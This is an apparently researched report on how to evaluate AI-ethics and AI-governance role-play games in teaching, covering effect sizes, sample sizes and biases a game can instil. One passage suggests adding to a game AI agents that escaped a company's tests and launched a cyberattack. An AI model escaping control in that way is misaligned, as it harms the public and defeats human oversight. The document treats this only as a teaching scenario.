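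Players in the *Empaville* study rated on a ten-point scale whether they had acted more as themselves or as their character, and 72 of 108 gave a score of 6 or more. The question is worth copying because, if most players had acted as themselves, any gain in perspective-taking would more likely have come from the discussion than from the roles.

Attitudes are easy to measure but hard to interpret, so students should give reasons for their opinions on the form. They should fill it in again some weeks later, because an exciting afternoon may change opinions only briefly. The other three measures also need a delayed follow-up, since a course aims to teach things that students still know when it ends.

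### A study that a teacher could run

Suppose 60 students take a course on AI ethics. The teacher picks 30 at random to play the game, so that the players aren't just the volunteers, and the other 30 study the same material in a different way.

Both classes need the same number of hours. Otherwise, the players might do better only because they spent longer on the subject. If the players spend an hour on the rules, four on the game and one on the debrief, the comparison class gets six hours too. Its students can read the same overview of AI applications, work through the health-monitoring product as a written case, and discuss what the company should do when the records leak.

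Both classes take the same tests a week before the game, a week after it, and about six weeks later. The comparison class has to take them all because taking a test produces learning by itself, even without feedback, as Karpicke (2025) explains in a review of the research.

Suppose the players' average score rises from 10 to 14 out of 20, while the comparison class rises from 10 to 13. A teacher who had tested only the players would credit the game with four points, but it added only one. If, six weeks later, the players average 13 and the comparison class averages 11, the game's advantage has grown to two points, although the players have forgotten some of what they learned. The comparison class can play the game too after that last test, so nobody misses out.

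Whoever scores the case analyses shouldn't know who wrote them, in which class, or when. An assistant can replace names with codes, shuffle the early and late answers together, and delete phrases such as "in our game". Half the students in each class got each case first, so scorers can't tell from the case whether an answer is early or late. Two people should score at least some of the answers separately and report how often they agreed.

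Collecting more answers doesn't correct a biased measure. An essay in War on the Rocks makes this point about wargames with AI players, comparing them to a scale with the butcher's thumb on it. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. Likewise, three hundred forms about perceived learning would give a precise figure for what players believe they learned. The essay also argues that most of the supposedly analytic wargames its writers reviewed had too few comparison runs, so even professionals with far larger budgets often don't do enough of them.

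### What controlled studies of simulations have found

Researchers usually report the result of such a comparison as an effect size. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. At an effect size of 0.5, the average student in the higher-scoring group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

The largest body of evidence is encouraging. Chernikova, Heitzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation-Based Learning in Higher Education*, combined 145 studies with 10,532 participants and found an average effect of 0.85. They counted only objective measures, such as knowledge tests and experts' ratings of performance, so they would have excluded the Amsterdam questionnaire, which relied on students' own assessments. The average effect was still 0.82 in the 53 studies that compared simulations with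 another kind of teaching.

A megagame's effect is likely to be smaller than the average across the 145 studies. The effect was 0.63 for role-plays, and 0.50 on teamwork and 0.44 on communication skills, compared with 1.06 on performing technical procedures. Of the studies, 126 came from medical education, where a student can practise inserting a tube on a dummy and an examiner can see whether it went in. Negotiating a treaty on AI has no result that can be checked as directly.

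The results also varied far more than chance could explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Chernikova and colleagues estimated, about one simulation in five has a negative effect. The average of 0.85 is therefore a weak predictor of a particular game's effect.

Some of their comparisons are relevant to megagame organisers. Simulations of up to an hour had an average effect of 0.65, compared with 0.81 for those lasting several hours. The average effect was 0.83 for learners who already knew the context and 0.67 for those new to it, which is consistent with Carleton's decision to lecture first. These differences are small relative to the uncertainty, and they come from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

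Simulations with a reflection phase, such as a debrief, had nearly the same average effect as those without one (0.78 and 0.80). Postgraduates and working professionals did better with reflection, but undergraduate and graduate students did worse (0.52 against 0.81). Chernikova and colleagues note that almost all the studies included some feedback, so students without a reflection phase still found out how they had done. In a megagame the debrief is often the only feedback on the subject, so this finding is not a good reason to drop it. But a debrief for beginners may need worked examples and corrections from the teacher, as well as questions about how they felt.

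*Effectiveness of Role-play Method* (2025), a smaller meta-analysis of 12 articles and 907 students, supports the general picture. It found that role-play had an average effect of 0.82 against comparison groups, with the largest gains in skills. Political science is the discipline closest to AI governance, but its evidence is thinner. The preprint *Playing Politics* (2025) reports that political science journals have published more than 300 articles on active learning since 2010, though most of the strong evidence for it still comes from science and engineering.

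### When students enjoy a class but score no higher

In several comparisons, students preferred role-play but did no better in the exam. King's College London (2019) summarises one by Sturges and colleagues, in which anatomy and physiology students found role-play moderately more engaging and satisfying than lectures, but their exam results didn't differ significantly.

In *Outsourcing Learning*, the political scientist Raymond (2015) reports a similar result from his own international relations courses. Students in 2006 considered a simulation of a Middle East crisis useful, but their exam scores were no better than those of students who had lectures and ordinary assignments. He then designed a role-play, *Europe1914*. Exam scores in 2009, when he used it, were no higher than in 2008, when the class had no simulation. When he used it again in 2011, scores were still lower than in 2008.

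In 2012 and 2013 Raymond used *Statecraft*, an online simulation that has much in common with an AI megagame. Students run invented countries as presidents and defence ministers, trade resources, research technologies and try to satisfy six domestic factions, which riot if their approval falls too low. Students who played it rated their agreement with "I learned a great deal in this course" 13 to 14% higher than the class without a simulation. Final grades showed no significant difference, so Raymond had turned to student evaluations. He treats these as an indirect sign of learning, but his earlier results give good reason to doubt this.

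His finding still matters to teachers, because *Statecraft* replaced many of his lectures with no apparent loss in grades. A megagame that teaches as much as six hours of lectures, and students like better, may be worth running. However, his courses had only 13 to 34 students each, and the readings and exams changed over the years, so he could easily have missed a gain or a loss.

Gamified teaching, which uses game elements such as goals and challenges in ordinary lessons, doesn't always raise enjoyment more than learning. *Von Wettkämpfen zu Rollenspielen* (2025), a German research summary from Clearing House Unterricht, reports a meta-analysis of such teaching by Dai and colleagues. The effect was 0.61 on cognitive outcomes, such as knowledge, and 0.44 on affective ones, such as motivation. Rules and goals alone had almost no effect (0.04). Adding challenges raised the effect to 0.49, and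 adding a fantasy element as well raised it only to 0.50. These figures give no reason to expect that an invented republic improves learning by itself.

Teachers can't judge enjoyment reliably by watching, either. The *Empaville* researchers expected players to rank campaigning highly, because the liveliest scenes came when players bargained for votes. Only 39 of 92 players put it among their three favourite phases. The most popular phase was a quieter one, in which players thought up projects. The researchers suspect that a few loud players had set the mood during campaigning.

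### How many players a study needs

A teacher usually wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. For a class measured before and after a game, the smallest average gain that can be detected on these terms is about 2.8 divided by the square root of the number of players, measured in standard deviations of the players' gains. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% limit, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance.

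With 28 players, the number who answered the Amsterdam form, the smallest average gain a study could reliably detect is 2.8 ÷ √28, or about 0.53 standard deviations. If students' gains on a 20-point test have a standard deviation of four points, that is about 2.1 points. If a game actually raised scores by one point on average, the result would be statistically significant only about one time in four.

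This calculation assumes there is no comparison class. Comparing the gains of 28 players with those of 28 other students raises the smallest detectable difference to about 0.75, because both averages are uncertain. To detect an effect of 0.63, the average for role-plays in Chernikova and colleagues' analysis, a teacher would need about 40 students in each class. Even with two classes of 34, the largest size in Raymond's course, a teacher could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 or more. When a study this small finds no significant difference, it often had too few students to detect one.

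These figures also assume that each player's result is independent of everyone else's. Teammates' results aren't independent in a megagame, because they hear the same explanations, have the same control player and are affected by the same unlucky dice rolls. The within-team correlation measures how similar their results are. A value of 0.2 means that a fifth of the variation in gains comes from differences between teams.

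Teams of six divide the effective sample size by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2, so 30 players count as about 15 independent ones, and the smallest detectable gain rises from 0.51 to 0.72. If there is no real gain, a teacher who ignores the teams and treats all 30 players as independent will still report one about 17% of the time instead of 5%. Teams of three, as in *Age of Intelligence*, would divide the sample size by only 1.4, so 30 players would count as about 21.

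Players in the same game also share an experience. Carleton's two games ended so differently that a study of either class alone would partly have measured that day's events. The *Empaville* researchers recognise this problem in their own comparison. British players reported acting in character slightly more than Moroccan players did, but there were four sessions in one country and two in the other, so a particular facilitator or group might have caused the difference.

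Several sessions are therefore better than one very large one. With teams of six in both classes, a study would need about 80 players and 80 comparison students to detect an effect of 0.63. Carleton averages 21 student players a year, so it would need nearly four years to collect the players alone. Four or five universities could do it in one term if they shared the game, the tests and the marking scheme.

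### Games about AI ethics

Small AI ethics games are easier to study than megagames, because a researcher can run many of them. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested one with 45 science and engineering students at KAIST, a South Korean university. The students worked in 15 groups of three, each with three AI participants and an AI facilitator. One AI participant stressed care for people at risk of exclusion, another duties and principles, and the third practicality.

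The groups discussed a smart contact lens that records its wearer's memories, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. They listed the people it might affect, then each wrote a review of the lens from the perspective of an assigned stakeholder. Finally, they identified the main problems and proposed solutions. The activity took about an hour, and students rated themselves before and after it on statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions".

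Their ratings rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and by 1.28 for reasoning about consequences, more than twice the effect of role-plays on tested outcomes in Chernikova and colleagues' analysis. Seo and colleagues calculated these effects as if the 45 students were independent, although they used the group as their unit when they counted whom students addressed questions to. Correcting for grouping would make little difference. If the correlation within groups were 0.2, the 45 students would be equivalent to about 32 independent ones, which is still plenty for an effect this large.

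The result is open to doubt because there was no comparison group and the students rated themselves on the same day, after an hour spent discussing stakeholders and consequences. They may have become better at spotting ethical problems, or they may only have learned that the researchers valued this skill. Asking them to list the possible harms of a new product before and after the exercise, and counting the plausible ones, would better distinguish these explanations. The design does have an advantage over a megagame, because the AI participants kept the same personalities in all 15 groups, whereas a forceful player in the journalist role can make one megagame session very different from the next.

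*Simulating Interdisciplinary Ethics in the Engineering Business through an AI Startup Game* (Goetze, 2026) describes a game played at a Cornell University workshop in September 2025. Participants from several disciplines played the team of an AI startup and faced a series of ethically contentious choices, and the scenario changed according to their decisions and chance. Goetze favours the game because an ordinary case study is static, so students analyse a decision somebody else has already made. Goetze acknowledges that the paper does not study whether the game works better, and hopes to examine this later.

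This argument would be fairly easy to test. Half the participants could play through the startup's story while the other half read it as an ordinary case and discuss it for the same length of time. Both groups would then write about a new company with a different product. If responding to choices is what helps, the players should do better on the new case.

Other games serve mainly to collect opinions. *Ethical playgrounds* (Mehnert, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players form a "Citizen World Council" that guides four kinds of technology, including language processing, and tries to balance progress with well-being. The organisers record players' hopes and concerns. Asking for the same opinions before play would take a few minutes and would show whether the game had changed them.

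A gain in understanding may not change what people do at work. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (*Power and Play*, 2024) studied 16 people in three company teams and one activist group, who played a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?* for an hour and a half. Players paired a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts, and discussed the possible harms. In interviews afterwards, they compared these conversations with their usual ones at work. Widder and colleagues concluded that the game could broaden discussion and help people find like-minded colleagues, but was unlikely to change products directly, because the power relations in a team stayed the same. A course could ask its students a year later whether they had raised an ethical concern in a project or job, and what happened when they did.

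## Can such a game teach the wrong lesson?

A megagame can change what players believe about AI without making their beliefs more accurate. Players might treat the game masters' view of AI as fact, conclude that an AI race is inevitable, get used to excusing harm, or learn things that are no longer true. Most of the evidence for these worries comes from organisers' observations and a few players' remarks, since none of the studies of these games checked whether players had picked up mistaken ideas.

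### The game masters' view of AI

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who run Intelligence Rising, write that the facilitators, as co-designers of the game, were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". The three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, so none of them is well placed to notice an assumption they all share.

Some of what players see comes from the facilitators' rulings. When the US team tries to nationalise an AI company, the facilitator requires extra checks, which might represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The facilitators then list it as a recurring pattern that nationalising AI companies is acceptable in China but not in the West. This may well be true of the real countries, but the players didn't discover it by playing.

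Over the years, the facilitators themselves grew more willing to accept China winning an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They had noticed that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. But only one of the 43 games took place in Asia, and many players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were less comfortable in Chinese roles. A cautious Chinese government in the game therefore mainly shows how Western players with an interest in AI imagine China. If watching the game affected even its designers, it could easily affect students who know much less about its rules.

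The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, to show players that it might be faster than they expected. By 2024 they found, to their chagrin, that the pace had been surprisingly accurate. A slower pace would have misled players more. However, someone playing in 2020 could not have known the pace would prove accurate, and the next exaggeration may be wrong.

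Players who know enough can argue back. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players often objected, for example, to a future in which one company becomes rich enough to control what happens next. The facilitators discuss this objection as a common misconception, although they accept that it may be a realistic view of markets. Perhaps nobody in a first-year class would know enough to raise such an objection, and if someone did, the game master might treat it as a mistake. It would be better to write the objection down and have the class look into it afterwards.

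### A race that the designers built in

In most games of Intelligence Rising, companies race each other and governments fall behind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that this would happen unless governments acted early. Avin and colleagues limited each organisation's AI talent partly because they hoped competition for it would make players more creative. Students who see all the teams racing may conclude that people always will, even though the rules gave these players strong reasons to race.

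An optional rule about treaties can make players look less trustworthy than they are. After the teams sign an agreement on AI, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply or try to cheat. Usually at least one team cheats, but this could happen even if most players were honest. If each of four teams independently keeps its word 80% of the time, all four do so in only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41% of games. At least one team therefore cheats in 59% of games, although on average more than three of the four keep their promise. The secret question may also suggest cheating to a player who hadn't considered it. In a class, a control player could instead wait for a team to bring up cheating.

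It is harder to blame the rules for the fact that no team ever delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all games, and many of the players knew about the risks. However, teams often reached this point on the final turn, when waiting probably meant giving up their chance to win. In some games players paused earlier, before anyone had built AGI, and the facilitators report that this often prevented a catastrophe. They consider such caution perhaps less realistic, but students should hear about those games too.

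Real companies and governments compete, so a game without rivalry would mislead students in a different way. *Age of Intelligence* is a reasonable compromise. It has no winning condition, and its companies need governments to buy their products. But no team is responsible for looking after the world as a whole.

### Does role-play predict real decisions?

Axios introduced Intelligence Rising as a project that "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. A game can't validate a worry that its designers wrote into the rules. Still, some research suggests that role-play can predict what people will do.

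*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared ways of predicting the decisions made in six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a steel company's investment decision and a quarrel over revenue between American football players and team owners. Some participants took the roles of the people involved and negotiated in groups, often for up to an hour. Others read about the conflict and predicted the decision using only their own judgement, and game theorists also made predictions. Everyone chose from a list of possible decisions, and random guessing would have been right about 27% of the time. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) compared the methods again on eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research.

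| Method | Correct in 2002, six conflicts | Correct in 2004, eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 28% | 32% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Role-play | 64% | 62% |

Role-play probably does better because it is hard to work out alone how several people will react to one another. *Role Thinking* tested whether 27 naval postgraduates and 103 second-year students could forecast these reactions by imagining themselves in the other side's position. Avin and colleagues, summarising research on this question, report that both experts and novices did very badly.

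Much of this evidence comes from two closely connected researchers. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues had collected 119 of the 158 role-play predictions in Green's first study. In *Assessing Game Theory*, a comment on that study, Armstrong (2002) argues that its design favoured the game theorists, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger, but he is not an independent judge. The later study supports him on game theory, since the theorists' small lead over unaided judgement disappeared, but it reused most of the same conflicts. The role-players could also see the list of possible decisions while they negotiated, which real negotiators can't.

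The two researchers' work also leaves it unclear how much the choice of players matters. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises choosing players somewhat similar to the people they represent. Most of Green's players were students, and they did well anyway. In eight of the 17 groups for the steel company, he gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and two financial and planning roles to students who were good with numbers. Five of those eight groups reached the real decision, as did five of the other nine. With so few groups, this difference doesn't show whether the casting mattered.

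Predicting the future of AI is much harder. Green's conflicts involved a few parties making one decision, and he knew the answer. A session of Intelligence Rising covers a decade or more of decisions about technology that doesn't exist yet. If role-players had an independent 64% chance of predicting each decision correctly, they would get five in a row right only about 11% of the time (0.64⁵). The research therefore gives little support for believing that an AI race will unfold as it did in a game. It gives better support for letting students negotiate, because they will meet reactions they wouldn't have thought of alone.

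### Getting used to excuses

Two Amsterdam players noticed how easily they could set ethics aside. One told Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences that morals slip when there are material goals. The other, who played "the bad guy" in Bouwer's pilot, found it easy to use "innovation" as an excuse. The designers had made such compromises tempting by giving some characters personal goals that conflicted with the interests of society.

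Noticing this may have been the most useful thing these two players learned. Someone who has caught themselves making a convenient argument may recognise it when a real company makes it, and a list of ethical principles is poor preparation for that. But a player who made the same excuses without noticing would only have practised them, and would have had nothing to tell the interviewer.

Research suggests that an assigned role can bias people's judgement, often without their noticing. Green describes a 1995 experiment by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues in which half the participants were told to act as the complainant's lawyer in a dispute and half as the defendant's. All of them then read the same material and estimated what a fair judgement would be. Their estimates diverged, and each side interpreted the material in its own favour. In an earlier experiment by Cyert, March and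 Starbuck (1961), people made different forecasts from identical numbers depending on whether the researchers had called them cost analysts or sales analysts. Statman and Tyebjee repeated that study in 1985 with consistent results.

These experiments measured people's judgements while they held the role, so they don't show that a student who defends a company for an afternoon will still favour it a week later. But they suggest that players who assure a control player that their health data is secure may sincerely believe it, even if they have read the same warnings as everyone else.

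A teacher can reduce this bias by having students read the common material before they know their roles. The class can also test itself for the bias. After play, but before anyone reveals the sealed goals, each student could write down how much a company should pay patients whose records have leaked. If the company's players name much lower sums than the government's players, the class is probably seeing something like Babcock's effect.

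Excuses also go unchallenged when nobody represents the people harmed. In one of Green's conflicts, all the players sat on the board of a drug company, and nobody spoke for the consumers. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their game concentrates on powerful actors and neglects marginalised ones. In *Age of Intelligence*, players running a company would be much less comfortable citing "innovation" to excuse a leak if they had to explain it to one of the patients, played by a control player.

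### Content that goes out of date

Intelligence Rising's designers judged in 2024 that their 2020 technology tree had been a surprisingly reasonable model of AI progress. The game was less accurate about companies because it concentrated on large firms, while startups were developing many of the most innovative systems. Its first version with fixed roles had Alphabet and Tencent, but in 2025 Axios gave OpenAI and DeepSeek as examples of the companies. The designers also added a rule for computing power after a participant asked for one.

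*Age of Intelligence* dates from 2024 and treats AI mainly as a product that companies develop and nations buy. It leaves out AI agents that act outside anyone's control, like those in RAND's *Robot Insurgency* scenario. Master Control could add them by tracing the cyberattack that grounded air traffic to agents that had escaped from a company's tests. Players would then have to decide who was responsible for an attack that no person had ordered. The question of whether a nation should share its safety protocols with competitors does not need updating.

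The EU AI Act, whose risk categories Palha and colleagues drew on for the game, has changed since 2024. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and has added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. A student who learned from the 2024 materials which uses count as high-risk would still know something useful, but could be wrong about when the duties apply and would not know about the new bans.

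Because the game is set in the near future, Master Control could announce the start of the high-risk duties as a world event. Teams that had put off documentation and human oversight would then have to pay for them quickly. The 2019 principles are more general, so they should need less revision. A teacher should check the overview at the research table every year and print the date on it, so that students know how old its information is.

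### What repetition and debriefing can correct

Playing a game more than once shows students how much its ending depends on chance and on the people in the room, as Carleton's two opposite endings did, but it can't correct a bias that every run shares. All 43 games of Intelligence Rising in the facilitators' study used much the same rules, so agreement among their results is weak evidence that those rules are realistic. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run their own games for comparison.

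A teacher with two groups could change one rule for one of them. For example, the facilitator could ask only one group the secret question about cheating on the treaty. If only that group's treaty collapsed, students would have reason to suspect that the rule caused the collapse, though two groups are too few to rule out a difference between the players.

Revealing the rules helps students separate what players chose from what the designers built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer a good model in a table that links recurring patterns to the rules involved. For example, it links widespread espionage to each team's cyber power and the option of secret actions. With a similar handout, students could review the main events of their own game and ask whether each came from a player's choice, a rule or a die roll.

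But knowing that the designers sped up AI progress doesn't tell students how fast it will be in reality. Knowing the rules doesn't necessarily stop the game from influencing people, either. The facilitators knew every rule, and they still say that running the game made them much more worried about a war over AI. Students need evidence from outside the game to judge whether that worry is reasonable.

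Disagreement in the debrief can expose a bad ruling, but it helps much less when everyone in the room shares the same mistake. If all the students expect AI to transform the world within ten years, they could dispute every ruling and never question the timeline, unless the teacher invites someone who expects it to take fifty years.
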